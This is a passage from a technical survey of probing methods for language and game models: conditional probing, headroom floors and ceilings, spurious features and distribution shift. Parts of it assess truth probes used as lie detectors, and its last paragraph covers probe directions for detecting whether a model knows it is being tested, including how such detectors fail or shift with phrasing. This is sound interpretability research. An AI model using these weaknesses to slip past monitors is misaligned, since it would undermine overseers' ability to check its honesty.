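One way to account for the input is to probe it too, and subtract that score from the score on the activations. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conditional probing* why this can mislead. Suppose that each of 100 words is a noun or a verb, and that for 90 of them the word alone determines which. A probe on word identity gets those 90 right and guesses half of the other ten correctly, for a score of 95. Suppose also that a layer uses context to encode the part of speech of the ten ambiguous words, but keeps no information about the other 90. A probe on that layer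 gets the ten right and guesses half of the 90 correctly, for a score of 55. Subtraction gives −40, even though the layer encodes the correct answer for every word that required context.

Conditional probing gives the probe both sources at once. If B is the baseline information and H the activation, the score is

performance on [B; H] − performance on B

In the example, this is 100 − 95 = 5, the number of extra words that the layer gets right. This measure does not penalize the layer for dropping information that the baseline already provides.

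Hewitt and colleagues base the method on a definition of usable information. In the standard theory of information, an encrypted document says as much about its topic as the original does, because some function could decrypt it. If only linear functions are allowed, the original says far more. Usable information about Y in R is the drop in uncertainty about Y from seeing R, where the uncertainty is

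H(Y | R) = the smallest average of −log f(R)(Y) over all allowed probes f

On this definition, a network can create usable information by computing, although it can't add any information in the standard sense.

In linear probing tests on ELMo, simple subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits of information about part of speech beyond the baseline of ELMo's word embeddings, and the second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between layers therefore came from the second layer losing information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, a transformer language model, part-of-speech information from context also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

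### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A conditional gain of 0.05 may be most of what was possible or very little of it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg therefore compares each score with two reference points. The floor is the score reachable from a chosen set of simple input features. The ceiling is the score reachable from the entire input, and the headroom is the gap between them. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

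U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For a numerical target T and simple features O, the ideal floor is the R² of the best possible prediction of T from O, which equals 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T). The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. Researchers usually have to estimate both by fitting models to data.

When the floor is low, the raw score can make a result look much worse than it is. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, on four datasets. On one, R² was 0.81, but a simple technical measurement already gave 0.60, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom. On another, R² was only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13, and the probe recovered 52%.

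Sometimes there is little or no headroom, so the probe's score can't show whether the model did the computation. This can happen when the target doesn't depend on what the model would have to work out. For example, whether an Othello square is occupied doesn't depend on flips, so it can be read directly from the list of moves. It can also happen when the input contains too little information. The first two moves of a chess game reveal little about the players' skill, so even a perfect model would barely beat the floor.

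### Othello without flips

For Othello, Garg built three floors, none of which simulates flips. The simplest uses only the move number and the position of the square. The next adds whether either player played on the square in the last four moves, and how far the square is from the latest move. The richest adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did, and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

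In the toy game, after 3 5 4, this richest floor would put black on squares 3 and 4 and white on 5. The true board has white on 3 and black on 4 and 5, so the floor gets only square 4 and the two empty squares right.

The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg refitted the probes on 1,000 random games and got the following results for linear probes.

| Floor uses | Floor, black/white | U, black/white | Floor, mine/yours | U, mine/yours |
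|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Also recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe's accuracy of about 74% is below the floor set by predicting each disc's color from who placed it, so it is no evidence that the network computes flips. The "mine" and "yours" probe, at 99%, closed 92% of the gap between the same kind of floor and perfect accuracy, a gap due entirely to flips.

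The U of −0.30 exaggerates the black/white probe's failure, because the 0.80 floor came from boosted decision trees, which can learn nonlinear rules. With a linear model, the floor is 0.76 and U is −0.07. The results were similar in conditional probing, where adding the activations to the placement features changed linear accuracy by −0.001 with black/white labels and by +0.180 with "mine" and "yours".

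Garg also tried a nonlinear black/white probe, which scored 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom. It trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, so its score probably understates what a nonlinear probe can read. Li and colleagues reached 98.3% with more data. That would be about 91% of the headroom above the same floor, although more data could also raise the floor.

The result also depends on which features go into the floor. A floor that estimated flips by rules of thumb would be higher than 0.80 and lower every value of U. Someone who chose only the first floor could report that the black/white probe recovers a third of the headroom. Garg therefore recommends choosing the floor before seeing the probe's score, or reporting a series of floors like this one.

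### Places, truth and users

Garg then reanalysed three well-known sets of probes on language models, estimating the floor from short strings of letters or words in the input, without using a language model. The resulting values of U are approximate. No one knows how well the best possible system could locate a city from its name, so Garg set the ceiling to 1, which tends to make U too low. The estimated floors tend to make U too high, because a better way of learning from the spelling would raise them.

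For the places and dates that Gurnee and Tegmark probed in Llama-2, the floor used strings of two to four characters from each name.

| Target | Spelling floor (R²) | U, 7 billion parameters | U, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
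| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The spelling of a place's name is surprisingly predictive of its location, but the probes for world and US places still recover most of what spelling leaves unexplained. The New York probes don't beat the spelling floor. Names there often contain a borough or a street number, and the larger model's score of 0.36 is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). The smaller model's score is below it. Llama-2 may still have a map of New York, because its activations could contain some of the map and have lost some of the spelling. A conditional probe could test for that.

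Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a linear direction in language models separates true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, wording alone predicted truth little or no better than guessing. But on two sets of statements comparing numbers, it predicted truth with 97% and 99% accuracy, so high probe scores on those two are weak evidence of what the model computed. Tests on a different dataset were more informative. After training on the number comparisons, a classifier that used only wording was right on 49% of statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes were right on 97%.

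A classifier that relies on wording can also do worse than guessing. One trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the numbers that had made a sentence true now made it false. The published probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 7% on the same test, which suggests it had learned something similar. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%, about the same as guessing.

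Wording explained the most in a study of user attributes. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that linear probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation scored 92% to 98%, and all four probes were within its margin of error. The probes used to steer the model scored slightly lower than the word-only classifier. However, language models wrote these conversations while playing users with known attributes, so the text revealed those attributes by design. The model may still keep track of its users, but we can't tell from these data. U is also nearly useless here, because the word-only scores leave so little room for improvement that a difference of one or two points can move U from positive to negative.

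### Does the state dominate the activations?

Kutluozen and colleagues raise a broader objection, that a linear probe may succeed simply because the network is wide. Suppose a layer contains d random nonlinear features of the input x, such as cosines with random frequencies. If a target z(x) is smooth enough, it equals an average over all such features, each multiplied by a suitable weight β:

z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x, ω)]

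Here ω stands for the random settings of one feature ψ. A layer with d features has only a sample of them, but a linear probe can use the same weights and take the sample average:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ β(ωᵢ) ψ(x, ωᵢ)

Every term has the right expected value, so the errors tend to cancel. If no feature is larger than K and the average of β² is at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. Doubling the width d halves this bound. With enough features, a linear probe can read almost any smooth function of the input from an untrained network.

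The argument shows that good weights exist, but a researcher still has to find them from limited data. The width needed also grows with R², which is larger for more irregular targets. With the old labels, linear probes and probes with a hidden layer both misclassified at least a quarter of squares when trained on the untrained 512-dimensional Othello network. Random features are therefore unlikely to explain the 99% accuracy of the "mine" and "yours" probes, although a direct test would train probes for those labels on an untrained network.

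Kutluozen and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call a linear world model. They write the activations as

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x)

where z is the state, scaled so that its variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, μ is a constant, and ε is everything in the activations that is uncorrelated with the state. A network meets the standard if ε varies little compared with Wz. The state must therefore account for most of the variation in the activations, whereas the definition from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires only that a simple function can read it.

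"Training Robust Linear Probes for World Models Inside Sequence Models" uses three tests. The first reverses the usual probe by predicting the activations from the state, and reports the share of the activations' variance that this prediction explains. A state with r independent variables can explain at most as much variance as the r directions in which the activations vary most, so the paper also reports the result as a share of that limit. The second test, spectral concentration, weights those r directions equally and measures how much of each is a linear function of the state. The third fits an ordinary probe under one condition and applies it under another.

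They first tried the tests on small simulated networks whose state was a point in a square. An ordinary probe recovered the point perfectly (R² = 1.000) from three networks with 1,024 units each. But the reverse score was about 0.2 for a random network, 0.78 for one trained to report the point, and 0.99 for one trained on the same task with a penalty on large weights. Reading the state from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the network to give the state more variance. Spectral concentration separated the networks less clearly at this width, since even the random network scored 0.71. Random networks also transferred nearly as well as trained ones once they were wide enough.

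For vision models, they drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, with people and animals in known positions. These are the results for DINOv3, averaged over the styles.

| Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse probe, R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse probe, share of limit | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Transfer to the other style, correlation | 0.46 | 0.10 |

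Training did more than the ordinary probe suggests, but the positions still account for less than a fifth of the variance. All six vision transformers tested beat their untrained versions on the reverse test. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model scored higher than the smallest on the ordinary probe (0.91 against 0.86) but lower on the reverse test (0.17 against 0.26). On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, trained models reached 28% to 36% of the limit, compared with 7% to 11% for untrained ones.

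The results were less clear on simpler images. On dSprites, a set of plain shapes, the reverse score was 0.61 for untrained DINOv3 and 0.09 for the trained model, although the trained model gave the better ordinary probe. On 3D Shapes, which shows one object against a plain background, raw pixels scored 0.84 without any network. Position, size and colour account for most of what changes in such images, so any representation that stays close to the pixels scores well. A high reverse score therefore doesn't show that a network computed the state.

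A low score doesn't show that the network doesn't use the state, either. Suppose two of a layer's 512 numbers hold the state exactly, and the other 510 hold unrelated information with the same variance. The reverse score is 2/512, or about 0.004, yet the next layer can read the state perfectly from those two numbers. Variance also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Halving the activations along one direction and doubling the weights that read them leaves a linear readout's output unchanged, but reduces the variance along that direction by three-quarters.

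In the simulation, the network without a penalty was trained only to report the state, and it did so almost perfectly. It couldn't have used the state more fully, yet over a fifth of its variance had no linear relation to the state. A model that predicts text or game moves has to represent many other things, so the state could easily account for a much smaller share of its variance and still matter.

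Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that low scores rule out only their strict kind of world model, and that the reverse and spectral tests undervalue states stored in directions with little variance or along curves. They expect steering a model along such directions to work on familiar data and get worse on new data, but they haven't tested this. Their transfer test is more useful for judging a probe's robustness because it can detect a state with little variance. It still needs to be compared with an untrained model, because the vision model CLIP had a correlation of 0.34 across the two cartoon styles and its untrained version had 0.31.

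## Why do probes learn spurious features?

Training a probe favors any information in the activations that helps predict the labels. If a nuisance variable such as the move number correlates with the target in the training data, a probe that uses it usually scores higher, including on held-out data from the same distribution.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose that a target T and a nuisance N are each −1 or +1, with both values equally common, and that they agree in 90% of the training examples. The activation has two coordinates. One is the target plus standard normal noise ε, and the other is the nuisance without any noise:

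h₁ = T + ε

h₂ = N

The best guess about T depends on how probable the activation is if T is +1, compared with how probable it is if T is −1. The first coordinate adds 2h₁ to the logarithm of that ratio. The second adds ln 9 when N is +1 and subtracts it when N is −1, because N matches T nine times as often as not. Halving the total gives the best linear rule, which is to guess +1 whenever

h₁ + 1.10h₂ > 0

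Logistic regression finds this rule if it has enough data. When N agrees with T, the rule is right 98.2% of the time. When they disagree, accuracy drops to 46.1%, because the nuisance shifts the score in the wrong direction by 1.10 and the target offsets this by only 1 on average. Overall accuracy depends on how often the two agree.

| Rule | Agree 90% (training) | Agree 50% (independent) | Agree 10% |
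|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + 1.10h₂ | 93.0% | 72.1% | 51.3% |
| h₁ alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| h₂ alone | 90.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the mixed rule, which leads by almost nine points and stays ahead until agreement falls to about 73%. More training data wouldn't help, because the mixed rule is already the best one for the training distribution. Ordinary training rewards using the nuisance, and nothing in it indicates which coordinate the researcher meant.

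If the noise in h₁ has standard deviation σ and the agreement rate is κ, the best weight on the nuisance is

(σ²/2) ln(κ / (1 − κ))

When the noise σ is 1, the weight on the nuisance is 0 for 50% agreement, 0.42 for 70% and 2.30 for 99%. Halving σ cuts the weight to a quarter. On this account, probes should rely on nuisances most when the correlation is strong and the network encodes the target poorly, for instance at an early layer where it hasn't finished computing the board state.

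### Nuisances in world-state data

In Othello, the move number is a nuisance variable because the board fills up as the game goes on. In *How High Is 0.6?*, predictions from only the move number and a square's position beat guessing, but they were right on just 39% of occupied squares, so the gain came from recognising empty ones. Which player placed a disc is also a nuisance variable when probing for the disc's current owner, and it can account for the linear black/white probe's entire score.

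In games between people, opening patterns are another source of spurious features. Karvonen notes that his chess probe was very confident that the black king was not on White's side of the board. That is usually true in human games, so a probe could learn it from the constant b without reading the activations. Probes for player skill must also be able to use spurious features, since even his probes on networks with random weights predicted skill better than chance. The choice of opening is plausibly one of these features.

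A place's country is an obvious nuisance when probing for its latitude, so Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries when they tested their probes. They also held out US states, which raised the average error in the largest Llama-2 model from 0.121 to 0.188, and New York boroughs, which raised it from 0.262 to 0.433. The borough error is not far from the 0.5 of random guessing, so the New York probe seems to have learned mostly about particular boroughs. For held-out countries, the probes tended to get the direction right but not the position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model represents geography and that the probe memorises how to convert that representation into human coordinates.

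Names and word associations are also nuisances. Some of the US place names in that study included the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". *World Properties without World Models* cites earlier work that predicted the coordinates, population and GDP of countries and cities from static word vectors, which give each word one vector based on the words it appears near. A latitude probe could therefore rely on associations with wealth, since richer countries tend to be farther from the equator.

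For truth probes, the main nuisance variable is wording. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured the correlation between the truth of statements and the probability Llama-2-70B assigned to their text. It was 0.85 for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and 0.95 for Spanish–English translations. Inserting "not" changed these correlations to −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that would make the sentence false.

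Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Whether the city and the country belong together is then

a = t × p

In a dataset with only affirmative statements, association (a) always equals truth (t), so more of the same data can't show which one a probe reads. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a 2024 result of this kind, in which a direction learned from affirmative statements mixed truth with something that depends on negation.

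Probes published by Marks and Tegmark show the effect. After training on affirmative statements about cities, they were right on 75% of the negated statements for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model but only 37% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Using a larger model therefore doesn't reliably prevent this, although the probes did better on the larger model when the wording changed from "larger than" to "smaller than".

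### When the target is perfectly encoded

In the two-coordinate example, the weight on the nuisance shrinks to zero as the noise in h₁ disappears. But *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use a nuisance even when the target is encoded perfectly.

If some coordinates depend only on the target and separate its two classes perfectly, while others depend only on the nuisance, a probe can reach 100% accuracy without using the nuisance. But many different probes reach 100%, and the fitting method determines which one is learned. Without regularisation, logistic regression on separable data moves towards the max-margin probe, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points.

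Suppose the positive examples are at (1, 2) and (4, −2) and the negative ones at (−1, −2) and (−4, 2). The first coordinate encodes the target and always has the right sign. A probe that uses only this coordinate has its nearest points at a distance of 1. A probe with weights (0.8, 0.6) has every point at a distance of 2:

0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2

0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 2

No other direction gives a larger margin, so this is the max-margin probe. It classifies all the training data correctly, but a new positive example at (1, −2) scores 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the probe labels it negative.

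The general proof works the same way. It starts with the probe that has the largest margin among those using only the target's coordinates. If the nuisance separates the training points nearest this probe's boundary by class, tilting the probe slightly towards the nuisance moves the boundary away from all of them. The other points were already farther away, so they stay outside the new margin if the tilt is small enough. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin, so the original probe was not the max-margin probe overall.

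Only the points nearest the decision boundary determine the max-margin probe. In the example, even if the points at (4, −2) and (−4, 2) made up 99% of the data, so that the nuisance nearly always had the wrong sign, the max-margin probe would be the same. Checking the overall correlation between target and nuisance can therefore miss the problem. However, probe training often uses regularisation or stops early, and the probe may never get close to the max-margin solution.

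Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without these assumptions. They trained probes for a concept on text classifiers that didn't use it, then repeatedly deleted the directions the probes found. If the probes had isolated the concept, the classifiers should have kept working. When the task was to tell whether one sentence contradicts another and the concept was negation words, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. On two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60%. On synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to chance even without any correlation, but more slowly, so repeated deletion does some damage by itself.

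Regularisation has a bias of its own. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the usual penalty on squared weights is equivalent to

Σ vₖ² / λₖ

where λₖ is the variance of the activations along direction k and vₖ measures how strongly that direction affects the probe's score. The same effect costs less in a direction with more variance. If the network in the two-coordinate example stored the nuisance as 5N, a weight of 0.22 would do the work of 1.10, at one twenty-fifth of the penalty. High-variance directions often hold something other than the target. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the first several separated different types of entity, such as cities and natural landmarks.

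Holstege and colleagues simulated almost the same situation, with a nuisance feature that agreed with the label in 90% of examples and was scaled up by 5, plus many coordinates of pure noise. With enough noise coordinates, logistic regression classified most of its 1,000 training examples by the nuisance feature and used the noise to fit the roughly 10% where that feature was wrong. Probes on language models often have thousands of weights, which is more than enough to do the same.

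### Measuring sensitivity to a nuisance

*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't necessary for it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explains why accuracy doesn't reveal this. Suppose a concept T and a spurious feature N are each 0 or 1, and one probe outputs the score T while another outputs T + 0.5N. The second probe gives every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative example a score of at most 0.5. Both probes therefore have a perfect AUROC of 1, but only the second probe's score changes when N changes and T doesn't.

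Klein measured how much this matters for probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes predicted properties of text rather than game states.

| Setting | Target | Nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| CEBaB, restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food |
| BiasBios, biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender |
| Amazon-Neg, product reviews | Negative opinion | Words such as "not" and "never" |
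| Amazon-1P, product reviews | Negative opinion | First-person words such as "I" and "my" |

For each setting, Klein fitted 70 standard probes, using seven layers and three fitting methods with various settings. Target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training texts. Klein then took several measurements:

- Decodability is the AUROC for the target on test data with the same correlation as the training data.
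- Leakage is how well the score predicts the nuisance among texts with the same target value.
- The conflict score is the AUROC for the target on only those texts where target and nuisance disagree.
- Nuisance sensitivity, or CF_N, is the average change in the score when an edit to the text flips only the nuisance, divided by the average gap between the two target classes on data where target and nuisance are unrelated.

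A CF_N of 0 means that flipping the nuisance doesn't shift the score on average, and a CF_N of 1 means that it shifts the score as much as changing the target would. In the two-coordinate example, flipping N moves the mixed rule's score by 2.20 and the gap between classes is 2, so CF_N is 1.10. The mixed rule's decodability is 0.98 and its conflict score is 0.44. For h₁ alone, CF_N is 0, and decodability and the conflict score are both 0.92.

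People wrote the edits for CEBaB, and a language model wrote the rest. Klein kept only the edits that two language-model judges accepted. The share accepted ranged from 41% for CEBaB to 93% for BiasBios. For comparison, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which barely changed the scores.

The table shows the results for 90% agreement. It includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one's, to within 0.01.

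| Setting | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | CF_N, Qwen | CF_N, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| BiasBios | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon-Neg | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon-1P | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Equally accurate probes differed up to several-fold in sensitivity, though all the values were small on Amazon-Neg. For some CEBaB probes, changing only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. The 90% correlation is plausible, at least for BiasBios, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

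Among probes within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the rank correlation between decodability and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and model. Higher decodability was therefore a poor guide to which probe was less sensitive to the nuisance. Checking that a probe responded to its target did not help either. On CEBaB, every probe near the best AUROC responded fully to edits that changed the opinion of the service, regardless of how sensitive it was to the opinion of the food.

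### Correlated training data and overlapping directions

The two Amazon settings help separate the effect of the training sample from that of natural language. Negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. Yet when Klein made each nuisance agree with the target 90% of the time, the median CF_N was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. The probes picked up a correlation between first-person words and the target that existed only in their training sample.

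When the target and nuisance were unrelated in training, the average shift mostly disappeared. CF_N stayed within 0.08 of zero for the best probes on BiasBios and both Amazon settings. On CEBaB it still reached 0.28 for Qwen, and the shifts for individual reviews were larger than the average because shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

Removing the correlation isn't always enough because the network may encode the two properties in overlapping directions. Suppose the activation is Tu + Nv plus noise, where u and v are unit vectors. If T and N are unrelated, the difference between the class averages points along u. Changing N from 0 to 1 then changes the score by u · v, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. On CEBaB, this cosine was between 0.65 and 0.83 for service and food. In Klein's simulations with unrelated T and N, greater overlap raised the sensitivity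 of standard probes by more than 0.8 but changed their AUROC by at most 0.03.

### Choosing a cleaner probe

Klein's selection rule is to pick the probe with the highest conflict score on development data, which are texts used for neither training nor testing. This needs nuisance labels but no edited texts. The table gives the resulting CF_N for Qwen after training at 90% agreement. Its last column adds 35 probes fitted after erasing the nuisance by removing the average difference in activations between the two nuisance values within each target class.

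| Setting | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict score | Highest conflict score, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| BiasBios | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Amazon-Neg | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Amazon-1P | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Gemma's results followed the same pattern. AUROC fell by an average of at most 0.012 with standard probes and 0.007 with erased probes included. Choosing the probe with the least leakage was less reliable and gave slightly worse results on Amazon-Neg. A good conflict score doesn't prove that a probe is free of spurious features, since scoring examples by −N would rank every conflict case correctly without using the target.

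Erasure also reduced sensitivity, though not to zero, when Klein chose every probe by AUROC. On BiasBios with Qwen, sensitivity fell from 0.22 for an ordinary logistic probe to 0.07 for an erased one, at equal accuracy. On CEBaB, it fell from 0.83 to 0.34, but it is unclear from the data whether the two probes were equally accurate.

These methods apply only to nuisances that someone has thought of and labelled, and Klein tested one nuisance at a time on two fairly small models. The two judges often disagreed about the edits, and two further language models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as faulty, for example because they changed the strength of the opinion. Klein's choice of which edits to keep hardly affected the ranking of the probes, but it did change the size of the effect on CEBaB.

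Board games allow cleaner comparisons because the rules determine what has changed, so no judge is needed to confirm that two games reach the same board. In the toy game on five squares, the moves 1 2 3 and 1 3 2 both lead to a board with white on 1 and black on 2 and 3. White placed the disc on square 2 in one game and the disc on square 3 in the other. If a probe's scores for the board differ between the two games, they depend on the order of the moves or on who placed each disc.

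## What happens to probes when the data change?

A held-out score measures how well a probe performs on new data of the same kind it was trained on. Researchers often want to use probes on other kinds of data too, such as games between strong players when the probe was trained on random games. Such a difference between training and test data is called a distribution shift, and several kinds matter for probes of world states.

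| Kind of shift | Example in Othello |
|---|---|
| New states | Only the test games open on C5 |
| New surface form | The test games use different tokens for the same squares |
| New style of play | The training games are random and the test games are from championships |
| Longer sequences | The training positions come from the first 20 moves and the test positions from the last 20 |
| New combinations | Discs on A1 and H8 each occur in training, but never together |

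Real shifts often combine several of these. Random chess games run longer than human ones, so if a probe is trained on human games and tested on random ones, both the positions and the game lengths change. Walker and Lyons (*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, 2026) therefore built three test sets of 10,000 games each: human games, random legal games, and random legal games cut to the lengths of the human ones. Comparing the human games with the cut games shows the effect of play style at a fixed length.

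### Splitting by whole game

Even an ordinary held-out score can mislead if positions from one game end up in both the training and the test data. An Othello move changes only the square played and the discs it flips. If a researcher shuffles all positions and trains on 80% of them, almost every test position has a near-copy in the training data, one or two moves away in the same game. With "mine" and "yours" labels, the near-copy is two moves away, because the labels swap every turn. A probe could then score well by memorising particular games.

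The remedy is to assign each whole game to a single split. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* used 3.5 million games for training, 512 for deciding when to stop training, and 1,000 for testing. For text, the equivalent unit might be a document or a conversation.

Splitting by game doesn't make the test positions new, however. There are only 244 ways to play the first four moves of Othello, so nearly every test game begins like many training games. Testing on new states requires holding out part of the game tree, as Li and colleagues did when they removed every game that opened on C5. They used that split to test the model's moves, not a board probe.

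### Three explanations for a falling score

When a probe's score falls on new data, the probe may have relied on a nuisance that no longer predicts the target. The model may also encode the target differently in the new data, or the input may contain less information about it. The simplest way to start separating these explanations is to fit a second probe to the new data, which splits the fall into two parts:

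fall = (old score − refitted score) + (refitted score − transferred score)

The old score is the first probe's score on the old data, and the transferred score is its score on the new data. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, the old score was 93.0% accuracy when target and nuisance agreed in 90% of cases. When they were unrelated, the transferred score was 72.1%, and the best probe for the new data scored 84.1%. Of the 20.9-point fall, 12.0 points came from using the old probe. The other 8.9 were unavoidable because the nuisance was no longer informative.

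| Explanation | Refitted probe | Directions, with the nuisance balanced in both datasets | Floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe relied on a nuisance | Regains much of the loss | Similar | The ceiling stays well above the transferred score |
| The model encodes the target differently | Regains the loss if the new encoding is linear | Different | Little change |
| The input carries less information | Stays low | Often similar | The ceiling falls |

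Balancing the nuisance matters when comparing probe directions. In the example, the old probe has weights (1, 1.10) and the refitted one has weights (1, 0), so their cosine is 0.67 even though the network's encoding hasn't changed. Two directions can also have a low cosine but give nearly the same scores if they differ only along axes on which the activations barely vary.

The moves in a complete transcript always determine the board position, so changing the data can't lower the best accuracy a board probe could reach. If a board probe gets worse on complete transcripts, the problem must be in the probe or in the model's representation. The input gives only partial evidence about other quantities, such as a player's skill, so the best possible accuracy for those can fall when the data change.

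### When the input becomes less informative

*How High Is 0.6?* includes an experiment in which lost information was the right explanation. Garg trained small transformers on simulated meta-analyses, where several studies estimate the same effect μ. Each study reports an estimate xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which reflects its limited sample. The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance τ² that the transformer never receives:

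xᵢ ~ N(μ, σᵢ² + τ²)

The best estimate of μ weights each study by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the model needs to estimate τ² from the spread of the results. The main probe target was the logarithm of the total weight.

Garg then changed the data so that sampling variance typically made up 71% of the total variance, up from 31%. This makes τ² harder to infer. If τ² is 0.2 and the sampling variance is 0.09, the variance of the results is more than three times what it would be if τ² were zero. With a sampling variance of 0.49, it is only 1.4 times as large, and the extra variation is easy to mistake for chance.

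| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor, from the sampling variances alone | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling, from the whole input | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third, but the probe recovered a slightly larger share of the headroom (the gap between floor and ceiling). The floor and ceiling are exact because Garg knew the process that generated the data. The results for τ² itself were similar: R² fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while the share of headroom recovered rose from 0.84 to 0.85.

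With linear probes, the gain from adding activations to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but it stayed at 0.95 of the headroom that linear probes could reach. Judged by conditional probing alone, the representation would have seemed to deteriorate.

The transformer's predictions still got much worse. Its error rose 12- to 15-fold. Before the shift, its error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knows τ², and afterward it was more than twice that estimator's error. A stable share of headroom is therefore evidence about how well the model represents these two quantities, not about how well it performs overall after the shift.

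### New wording and new tokens

Negating a statement reverses its truth with only a small change in wording. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained truth probes on the language model LLaMA-30b, using statements about six subjects such as animals and cities. The probes were small neural networks, not linear ones. They were right on 81% to 83% of statements about a seventh subject, scientific facts, but on only 37% to 41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that ignored negation would have scored about 18%, so the negation did change some of the probes' outputs, but too few for them to get most of the negated statements right.

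Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably never found a representation of truth. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show whether LLaMA-30b lacked such a representation. A flexible probe could also have learned too little from a few hundred negations on one subject.

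Linear probes on the later Llama-2 models did much better. Marks and Tegmark trained them on both affirmative and negated statements about cities, and Garg reports that they were 96% to 99% accurate on negated translations. A classifier given only the wording was at chance. Those models therefore had a direction that worked for both forms, which probes trained only on affirmative statements had not found. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesises that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, though it uses a low threshold for success, an AUROC above 0.5.

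Changing the tokens can change every probe direction even when the world state stays the same. Chawla and colleagues trained one model on ordinary Othello and on a copy of the game with the tokens for the squares scrambled. Linear probes could read the board in both games, but matching directions had an average cosine of 0.03, about the same as random ones. When one set was rotated to fit the other as closely as possible, the average cosine was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. A probe from one game would presumably be useless on the other, even though the model represents both boards in the same arrangement. Refitting the probe would restore its score.

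Directions also change greatly with the phrasing of ordinary text. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to detect whether a language model represents that it is being tested. Each direction is the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six phrasings of each kind of prompt and put all 36 pairs around identical task text. Two directions from the same pair of phrasings, fitted to different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

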